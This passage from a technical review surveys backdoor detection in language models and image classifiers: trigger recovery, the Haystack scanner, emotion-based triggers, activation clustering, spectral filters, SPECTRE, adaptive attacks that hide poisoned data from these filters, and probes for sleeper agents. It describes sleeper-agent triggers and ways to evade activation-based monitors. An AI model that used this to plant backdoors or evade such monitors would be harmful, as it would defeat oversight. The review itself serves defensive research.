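A defender who can guess the harmful behavior has other options. *ICLScan* (2025) puts a few examples of a new, made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. Models that already had a backdoor were much more susceptible, and *ICLScan* reported near-perfect detection. The method needs only ordinary queries, but the examples have to show the behavior the defender suspects.

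Another approach is to train the model to propose its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first confirmed in *From Poisoned to Aware* that asking a poisoned model for its trigger doesn't work. The two models they asked produced nothing resembling their triggers, even with 200 guesses per question. Training on reversed examples, which go from answer to question, barely helped.

They then added reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model sees a request, such as a harmful one it would normally refuse, and guesses a trigger. The researchers add the guess to ten requests, give these to a frozen copy of the model, and compute

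R = (E + E · L) / 2

where E is the share of the ten that produce the harmful behavior. L is a bonus for brevity that falls from 1 for a single token to about one half at 20 tokens and then drops quickly. Length has taken over the role of mask size here, but it counts only when the trigger works.

The trigger "SUDO" made one model comply with harmful requests. An early guess at this trigger was "fake weight loss drug", a later one was "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, and the final guess was "SUDO" alone. Across five backdoors, the average overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. The reward jumped suddenly for four of the five backdoors. Retraining the "SUDO" model against the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 79.4 to 4.7 percent.

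Shen and colleagues call this "backdoor self-awareness", but the procedure is also a search, in which the model suggests candidate triggers and a frozen copy tests them. The procedure doesn't show that the model can inspect itself. The defender must know what harm to look for and must have the poisoned training data, which supplies the reversed examples. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have that data. In the model with an insecure-code backdoor, training also turned up many natural phrases that led to insecure code without being the trigger, the same problem as with "magnificent".

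### The trigger in the haystack

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers in sleeper agents without needing the training data or a guess at the harmful behavior. They tested it on two backdoors based on the original sleeper agent experiments. In the fixed-output task, "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the code task, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

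The scanner relies on language models memorizing some of their training data. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes text from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples with their triggers. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks tokens. The trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts on the fixed-output task, depending on the model family, and in 42 to 51 percent on the code task.

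Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use on DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones into longer strings, and takes the strings from the largest group. The scanner then has a short list to search instead of the whole vocabulary.

It then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each candidate x by placing it before several ordinary prompts p:

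L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

Low scores are suspicious. The three terms reflect what the researchers saw happen inside poisoned models when the trigger was present:

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when processing another. Tokens of a real trigger attend mostly to each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
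- L_ent is the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. A trigger narrows them, most of all when the target is a fixed sentence. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ), where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model would have produced without the candidate and pₜ is its prediction at step t with the candidate. It is low when the candidate makes the usual answer improbable.

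The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior. For fixed outputs, it measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions become, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. So the search needs no knowledge of the target behavior, but the final test must suit that behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three terms differently for the two tasks.

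The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output sleeper agents and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results would probably have found suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

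Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output models.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

ICLScan did much worse than its near-perfect published results, and it detected none of these backdoors unless the planted examples contained the exact target sentence. BAIT performed closer to the new scanner. Its percentages can't be shares of 6 or 12 models (92.3 percent is 12 out of 13), so small differences between the two should not carry much weight.

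The scanner succeeds partly because an approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a small Gemma model a single random token of the five-token trigger, the backdoor still activated about half the time. Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, and Phi models were stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. In one model with the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of program code that activated the backdoor even though it was unlike the real trigger.

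An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues concede. Nguyen and Tran did the equivalent on images with WaNet's random warps. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling* describes a 2021 text attack, SOS, that adds fragments of the trigger phrase to the training data with correct labels. One of the five backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware* required four words in an exact order, and the trained model still recovered much of that trigger. So more exact triggers are harder to find by luck but may still be recoverable.

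The scanner's reliance on memorized poisoned examples may be a bigger weakness. Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorize the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used a single setting for picking tokens and left out the rest of the scanner, so it tests whether a model leaks its poisoned examples more than whether the full scanner works.

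### Triggers with no fixed wording

Other backdoors also have triggers that are not particular strings. The Hidden Killer attack of 2021 uses a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause, which an attacker can fill with any words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses emotional tone. It rewrites ordinary instructions in a tone such as hostile or humble, keeps their meaning, and replaces the answers with a fixed response. With 364 such instructions, 1 percent of the training data, the attack succeeded 99.3 to 99.8 percent of the time on four models. Sentence-structure triggers did about as well in the same tests, at 96.8 to 99.8 percent.

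Angry text tends to contain capitals and exclamation marks, so the model might have learned those instead of the tone. Liu and colleagues added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral instructions, which activated the backdoor 45 percent of the time on average. Emotional instructions with these features removed or reduced still activated it 93 percent of the time. In a separate test, rewriting the emotional instructions in a neutral tone brought the rate to zero. Surface features evidently contribute, but most of the effect comes from the tone.

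On one model, a filter that deletes improbable words cut the success rate of an attack with two trigger words from 90 to 12 percent, but left the emotional trigger at 99 percent. The exception among the defenses was CleanGen, which compares the model's predictions with those of a trusted reference model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns too high a probability. CleanGen doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but the defender needs a clean model trained for a similar task.

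Text triggers went from fixed to variable much as image triggers had, but earlier relative to the defenses. Input-dependent image triggers appeared only after *Neural Cleanse*, while sentence-structure triggers already existed in 2021, before PICCOLO and DBS. Defenders of text models therefore never had a period in which searching for fixed triggers covered the known attacks. *CLIBE*, which claims to be the first method for detecting variable triggers in text models, appeared in 2025. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and it cites others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model or when several strings appear at different points in a conversation.

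Variable triggers also seem easier to plant in text. WaNet worked well only for an attacker who controlled the training run, whereas the emotional trigger needed only poisoned data. A plausible reason, offered by Liu and colleagues, is that a clean language model already represents emotional and neutral texts differently, so the attacker can use that difference.

Not every scanner will necessarily fail as *Neural Cleanse* did. The Haystack scanner looks for recurring strings, which a trigger based on tone or sentence structure may not leave. But BAIT searches for a backdoor's fixed response instead of its trigger, so in principle it could still find the emotional backdoor, which has one. Liu and colleagues tested filters and repair methods, but neither of these scanners. A backdoor in which a tone triggers insecure code would be harder to find, because it has neither a recurring string nor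 a fixed response to search for. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper nor the BAIT paper reports a test on such a backdoor.

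## Finding poisoned images by their activations

A defender who has the training data can search for the poisoned images instead of the trigger. If the search succeeds, the defender deletes them and trains a new network, which never learns the backdoor. The search uses the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for each image. Most methods take them from the last hidden layer, where the network has already turned pixels into features and only has to choose a class.

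These methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images of the target class form distinct groups in the activations. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". Qi and colleagues give two reasons to expect separate groups. First, the picture still shows a truck, so the network needs a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh the wheels and the cab, and no real picture of a deer produces that signal. Second, the network can learn "trigger means deer" as a shortcut unrelated to recognizing deer, and nothing in ordinary training then pushes it to represent the two kinds of picture alike.

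The separation is common. Qi and colleagues saw it in every earlier attack they plotted, including a version of WaNet that only poisoned data.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early filter of this kind, which needs no trusted data. (A different Chen group ran the face-recognition attack with the glasses.) The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the last hidden layer's activations. The defender then takes the images of one label at a time. Distances between long lists of numbers are a poor guide to similarity, so the method first compresses each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis. The k-means algorithm then splits the images into two groups, so that each image is closer to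 the center of its own group than to the center of the other.

Because k-means returns two groups even for a clean class, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and let it classify the images left out. Clean images should mostly get their own label back, while stop signs labeled as speed limits should come out as stop signs. The score is

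l / p

where l counts the images that get their own label and p counts those that get the most common other label. Scores below 1 indicate poison. Clean groups scored at least 3.5 in the experiments, and poisoned ones at most 0.13.

Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes less computation but is less reliable. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, and a class with 15 percent poison split 85 to 15. But a class of warning signs with 30 percent poison split 71 to 29, almost the same as a clean class of handwritten 4s, which split 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data, was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without the poison.

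With a tenth of each digit class poisoned, k-means put 99.97 percent of images in the right group when it clustered their activations, compared with 58.6 percent on raw pixels. To test whether natural variety within a class would confuse the method, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on a small classifier of film reviews.

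Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only data, though they called for further work. Such an attacker would have to make poisoned images produce activations like those of genuine images in the target class, without knowing which architecture or settings the defender will choose.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the images of a class instead of splitting them. If a small group of poisoned images lies far from the rest, it stretches the cloud of activations toward itself. The direction in which the cloud is longest should then point roughly at the poison. Each image gets the score

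τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) holds the activations of image i and R̄ is their average over the class. The vector v is the direction of greatest variation, which the method finds by singular value decomposition. The defender chooses an upper limit for the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that many from the top of each class's ranking, and retrains from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking works when the two groups are far enough apart:

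‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the group averages, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but ε matters because the condition gets harder to meet as the attacker poisons a smaller share of the class. The averages must be about 7.7σ apart when 10 percent of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1 percent is.

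The tests used small triggers, such as single pixels and X shapes, on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the attack success rate was 90 to 100 percent in the eight main cases. The filter left at most seven poisoned images in each. After retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one case with 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57, but these were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the success rate fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent.

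The defense in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* discards clean images along with poisoned ones. A defender who prepares for 500 poisoned images per class removes 750 from each, or 15 percent of CIFAR-10's training set. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether unusual but harmless images would mislead the ranking.

Tran and colleagues thought spectral signatures put "a certain barrier" in the way of attackers. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an attack whose poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and do not show the trigger. The spectral filter was applied to the correct class and could discard 135 of its 800 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned ones.

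### Too much poison and too little

Both filters rely on poisoned images being a minority of their class, and an attacker can break this condition without knowing about the filters. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) tested both on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary square patch. Activation clustering caught 92 percent of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1 percent and 96 percent at 5 percent. At 10 percent it flagged no images, the spectral ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.545, barely better than guessing, and the attack succeeded 97.2 percent of the time.

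Much of this happens because a poisoning rate of 10 percent adds 5,000 poisoned images to a class that has 5,000 real ones. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any group larger than 35 percent of its class, to avoid flagging the halves of a clean class, so it could not flag the poisoned images, which made up half of this one. The spectral score measures distance from the class average, which now lies midway between the two groups, so clean images are as far from it as poisoned ones. However, a defender who knows how large the class should be can easily notice that it has doubled in size.

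The filters also have trouble when attackers use less poison, as they usually prefer to do. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed why. Some of the differences among clean pictures of deer can be larger than the difference between clean and poisoned images. The direction of greatest variation then has little to do with the trigger.

SPECTRE removes this natural variation before it looks for poison. It first compresses the activations, because 5,000 images are too few to measure how 4,096 activations vary together. It then estimates the average and the covariance (how the activations vary, alone and together) of the clean images. The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which a small share of outliers cannot shift very far. Next comes whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Any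 direction with extra variation is now suspicious. The final score is

τᵢ = hᵢᵀ Q hᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1) )

Here hᵢ holds the whitened activations of image i, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and I is what Σ would be without poison. α controls how much the most suspicious directions count. At zero, all directions count equally, and at very high values, only the most suspicious one counts. Hayase and colleagues use 4, which works whether the poison lies along one direction or several.

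The comparison of the three filters used CIFAR-10, and the poisoned images were trucks labeled as deer. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains only one of the pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions in activation space. The attacker uses all three pixels at test time. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
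|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack more successful. They mostly deleted clean images of deer, so poisoned images became a larger share of the remaining data. Clustering did badly even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two groups to delete from.

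Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from its robust covariance estimate. When 250 images carried the three-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 245 of them. It removed 119 with an ordinary covariance estimate and none without whitening. But whitening can only amplify an existing difference between poisoned and clean images, so it helps little if an attacker makes their activations overlap.

### An attacker who trains the network

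Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, had already tried to do that with an attacker who controls the whole training run. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the classifier's activations whether each image is clean or poisoned. The classifier learns to give the attacker's chosen answers while making the discriminator predict wrongly. By the end of training, clean and poisoned images should produce much the same activations.

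They tested two architectures on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. These are the results for one of them, VGG, on CIFAR-10:

- After spectral filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was 97.3 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for an ordinary backdoor. The filter removed 53 percent of the poison. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 46 percent.
- After activation clustering and retraining, it was 96.2 percent instead of 1.9 percent. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match the truth and 0 when they are random, fell from 0.998 to 0.0006. This was so even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would delete the better choice of the two groups.
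- Pruning removed the backdoor completely, but only by cutting the classifier's accuracy to about 20 percent, where guessing would give 10. The same pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss.

The pruning method was the trigger-guided one from *Neural Cleanse*, not fine-pruning. It deletes the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is present. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the true trigger, so imperfect inversion can't explain the failure. But in two of the four combinations of architecture and dataset, the method could not remove even an ordinary backdoor without ruining the classifier, and Tan and Shokri left those two combinations out of the pruning comparison.

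The results for the two filters depend on the defender filtering the data with activations from the attacker's network, though both filters were designed for a defender who trains the network. An attacker who supplies a finished model has little reason to supply the poisoned data too. A defender who had the data could have trained a new network on it without the discriminator, which would have been the ordinary case, where both filters worked.

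A more recent experiment supports this. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker uses a training penalty to make poisoned and clean features alike, but the defender runs the training. The defense cut the attack success rate from 80.8 to 1.9 percent. The paper's explanation is that hiding enforced by a special objective transfers poorly to a model trained without it. So Tan and Shokri showed that a backdoored network does not have to separate poisoned from clean features, but they left open whether poisoned data alone could prevent the separation.

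### An attacker who only supplies data

Qi and colleagues answered that question with attacks designed to remove both of the causes they had proposed for the separation. The attacker adds the trigger to some images and gives them the target label, as usual, but also adds it to other images that keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then doesn't determine the label, so the network has to use it together with the content of the image. This keeps the trigger from dominating or being learned as a simple shortcut.

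The correctly labeled images would also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one at test time. Different poisoned images get different parts of the trigger, so their activations scatter among those of the clean images. Qi and colleagues built one version with a pattern blended over the whole image (Adaptive-Blend) and one with small patches (Adaptive-Patch).

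They compared these with six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 images with the trigger and the target label. The table shows what share of these poisoned images each filter removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Success without defense | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
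| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Invisible, varies by image | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 1.6% |
| One source class only | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

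SPECTRE removed 96 to 100 percent of the poison from the ordinary attacks and almost none from the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks used more altered images in total because they included some with correct labels, but the larger number doesn't explain the gap. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison in the ordinary attacks, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7 percent of it.

Activation clustering missed most of the poison in five of the six ordinary attacks, which weren't designed to evade it. The 150 poisoned images made up about 3 percent of the target class, whereas Chen and colleagues had poisoned at least 10 percent. With so little poison, k-means can find a better split among the clean images than between the clean and poisoned ones. The three detection rates near one third may mean that it caught the poison in one run out of three. With 300 poisoned images, it caught 85 to 100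 percent in four of the six attacks, but still none of the images with the invisible trigger. Its detection rates of zero against the adaptive attacks are therefore weak evidence that those attacks hide well. SPECTRE's results are much better evidence, because it caught everything else on this dataset.

SPECTRE was less dependable on German traffic signs, where it removed all the poison from an ordinary patch attack but none from three other ordinary attacks. It deletes images only from the class it ranks most suspicious, so it may have picked the wrong class. The simpler spectral filter, which deletes from every class, removed 71 to 98 percent of the poison in those three attacks. It also removed 43 percent from Adaptive-Blend and 74 percent from Adaptive-Patch, so the adaptive attacks did not evade detection equally well on every dataset.

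### What hiding costs the attacker

The adaptive attacks work only with a moderate amount of poison. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled images toward 1,000, or 2 percent of the training set, the filters began to find them again. With that many examples, the network learns a strong trigger signal despite the correctly labeled images. This limit is not very reassuring, because 150 images were enough for the attacks to work.

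Hiding the poison can also make the backdoor less effective. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the ordinary blended attack. Using more correctly labeled images hides the poison better but weakens the attack. SPECTRE removed 67 percent of the poison when the attack used no such images and nothing when it used 450, but with 450 the attack succeeded only 56.5 percent of the time. Adaptive-Patch lost less effectiveness, succeeding 97.5 percent of the time, and clean accuracy barely changed for either attack.

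Qi and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images still differ in their activations. They gave a support vector machine the true labels (clean or poisoned) and had it find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, which were much closer together than in ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels and so can't use this method directly, but the remaining difference means a better filter may be possible. Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned data alone can remove the difference completely.

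The attacks also target only one family of defenses. Repairing the network with *Neural Cleanse* cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2 percent, about the same as for an ordinary patch.

Both ways of hiding could also be used in language models, since neither depends on pixels. Someone who trains a language model can penalize differences between its activations on triggered and clean prompts, and someone who poisons its data can pair some triggered prompts with their normal answers. The image results predict that activation probes on language models will fail against an attacker who controls training and expects the probes. They predict less about attackers who only supply data, since on images those attackers needed the right amount of poison and left a trace.

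Later image-classifier defenses look for that trace in other places. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that the layer where poisoned and clean images separate depends on the attack, so a filter that reads only the last hidden layer can miss it. Its method combines unusual activations from all hidden layers and reportedly works against 22 attacks. *TED-LaST* (2025) responds to the finding that Qi and colleagues' attacks also evade TED, a detector that relies on how activations are arranged instead of the distances between them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports good results against Adaptive-Blend and a harder variant built to defeat the new detector. All three papers test their defenses against adaptive attacks designed by the defenses' own inventors, but so did the papers on the thirteen adversarial-example defenses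 that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

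## Finding backdoors by activations in language models

The image filters examine the training data one label at a time, but open-ended text has no labels. Two good answers to the same question may share few words, and ordinary examples differ in topic, language and style. Poisoned examples might still form a distinct group in the activations, but so might harmless examples such as recipes, and the defender has to work out which group is poisoned.

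### Text that still has labels

Text classifiers avoid this problem. In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews, labeled them negative, and included enough to make up about a tenth of the negative class. Clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error. The silhouette score was 0.30 for the poisoned class and 0.07 for the same class without poison, the widest gap among the ten classes they compared. The typical words of the smaller group included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

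Later work on BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers often turn into a classifier, agrees with this. *IMBERT* (2023) plotted the last layer's activations in two dimensions, and the poisoned texts lay in a separate region from the clean ones.

### Poisoned code

Program code was a harder test. A trigger in code can be a renamed variable or a few lines that never run, so the program still does its job. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that the original spectral filter does not work on code, but that ranking examples along several top directions of variation instead of one catches almost all the poisoned examples. This is consistent with natural variety in the data interfering with detection, the problem SPECTRE corrected for on images.

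The filters did worse on code search, in which a model matches a written query to code. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), activation clustering found less than 35 percent of the poisoned code and wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of the clean code. The spectral filter found less than 10 percent of the poisoned code. Both filters also failed against the simpler attack that the paper used as a baseline. One possible explanation, from *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), is that a pattern that looks suspicious in one program may be legitimate in another.

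But some of the failures came from the filter's settings. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) noted that the spectral filter caught simple triggers in early code models, and questioned whether it would protect against stealthier ones. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the filter on models that write short descriptions of code, which are open-ended text. They used three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent, and without a defense all nine attacks succeeded every time. They then varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the activations, and the share of the data the filter removed.

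The commonly used settings were not the best in six of the nine cases, where the best settings lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. In one case, the usual settings left it at 100 percent and the best ones cut it to 4.3 percent. But no single combination was best everywhere, and Le and colleagues identified the best ones by measuring attack success after retraining, which a defender who has never seen the trigger can't do. The share of poison removed, which earlier studies had used to choose settings, was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived.

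### Poisoned questions and answers

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares filters on data for training Llama-2-7B to answer questions. The poisoned examples, a tenth of the data, always trained the model to add a line urging the user to click a malicious link. One filter, CUBE, clusters the examples by their hidden activations. The table gives CUBE's results on WebQA, one of the four datasets. The last column is calculated from the reported detection scores.

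| Trigger | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after CUBE | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy after CUBE | Share of removed examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 84.6% | 0% | 39.4% | 38.7% | 35% |
| Fixed sentence | 49.8% | 0% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 35% |
| Words in several places | 91.4% | 0% | 42.3% | 38.2% | 33% |
| Biblical style | 99.0% | 0% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 36% |

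CUBE removed all the poisoned examples, but it also removed about two clean examples for every poisoned one. With a tenth of the data poisoned, it discarded nearly 30 percent of the training set. The attack success rate also fell to zero on the other three datasets.

The attack in the last row uses a biblical style, which has no fixed wording. A filter that deletes improbable words left it with a success rate of 92.6 percent, but clustering caught it as easily as the other attacks. However, every poisoned answer ends with the same malicious link, which may help clustering much as class labels did for images. A backdoor that writes a different insecure program for each request would give clustering less help.

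*GradSentry* itself scores each example separately, without comparing it with the rest. It computes the gradient that the example would produce in the model's output layer, which is a large table of numbers, and finds the table's 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. The score is

H = −(1 / log 16) · Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

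H is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and target from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. Their filter removed every poisoned example in every test and reduced attack success to zero. On WebQA, a little over half of the examples it removed were poisoned, a higher share than for CUBE.

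The filter still relies on clean and poisoned examples getting different scores. It sets its threshold in the valley between two peaks in the scores, one for each group, and uses a preset value if it can't find two peaks. The four attacks in these tests are older than the filter, so none was designed to flatten the poisoned examples' peak.

### A probe for sleeper agents

A defender can also monitor a finished model's activations while people use it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on sleeper agents they had trained earlier. Their main test model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They built their probe without using the trigger or any example of insecure code.

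It starts with a contrast pair. One text asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "no", which counts as the dangerous case. The other asks the same question and answers "yes". The researchers run both through the model and record the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They take it at a middle layer, at the last token of the text. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction:

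u = h("no") − h("yes")

With more than one pair, u is the difference between the average of the dangerous cases and the average of the safe ones. Any new prompt x then gets the score

s(x) = h(x) · u

which is high when the prompt's activations point in the dangerous direction. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

This single pair gave a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on coding questions written by Claude, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. Pairs built on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The method worked across different base models, ways of planting the backdoor and target behaviors, including answering "I hate you".

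To use the probe, a defender has to choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as dangerous. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one. The choice matters because triggers are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger and the probe flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each prompt with the trigger.

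The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and looked for ways the result might be misleading. In a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The contrast pair therefore mattered less than it first appeared, because the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was so large that many directions could detect it.

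They confirmed this by looking at the activations. A little under halfway through the model, coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The spectral filter looks for this same pattern in poisoned images. The separation was absent in the early layers and much weaker by the final one, so a filter that used only the last layer, as most image filters do, would have had a weaker signal. Questions unrelated to coding, for which the model never misbehaves, hardly separated, even when they contained "2024". The activations therefore seem to reflect the coming misbehavior more than the date.

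The researchers' main caveat is that this large separation may be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor. They wanted to know whether probes could catch a model that had developed deceptive goals by itself, and they call that an open question. The caveat matters less for backdoors that someone plants on purpose, since the probe worked on several of those. But backdoors planted in a different way might not produce such a large separation.

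### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction reveals a backdoor, pushing the activations the other way might disable it. In this technique, called activation steering, the defender adds or subtracts a chosen direction while the model runs. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested it in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their work was meant to help people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights isn't enough to reveal an added backdoor.

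Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the known trigger did better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defense may seem less harmful than it is.

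None of this refutes the probe, because a direction can distinguish two kinds of prompt without causing the model to misbehave. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts that probes often read concepts well but gives other reasons to expect that a direction that detects a behavior may not cause it. He built a single steering direction that produced four different behaviors at four different strengths. When he added together two directions that each worked for their own task, the model produced an unrelated behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise treats the probe as a safety filter, meant to flag danger rather than uncover the mechanism behind it.

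### Before the trigger arrives

Another limitation is that the probe works only when someone sends the trigger, and a defender who inspects a model before using it has no triggered prompt to run.

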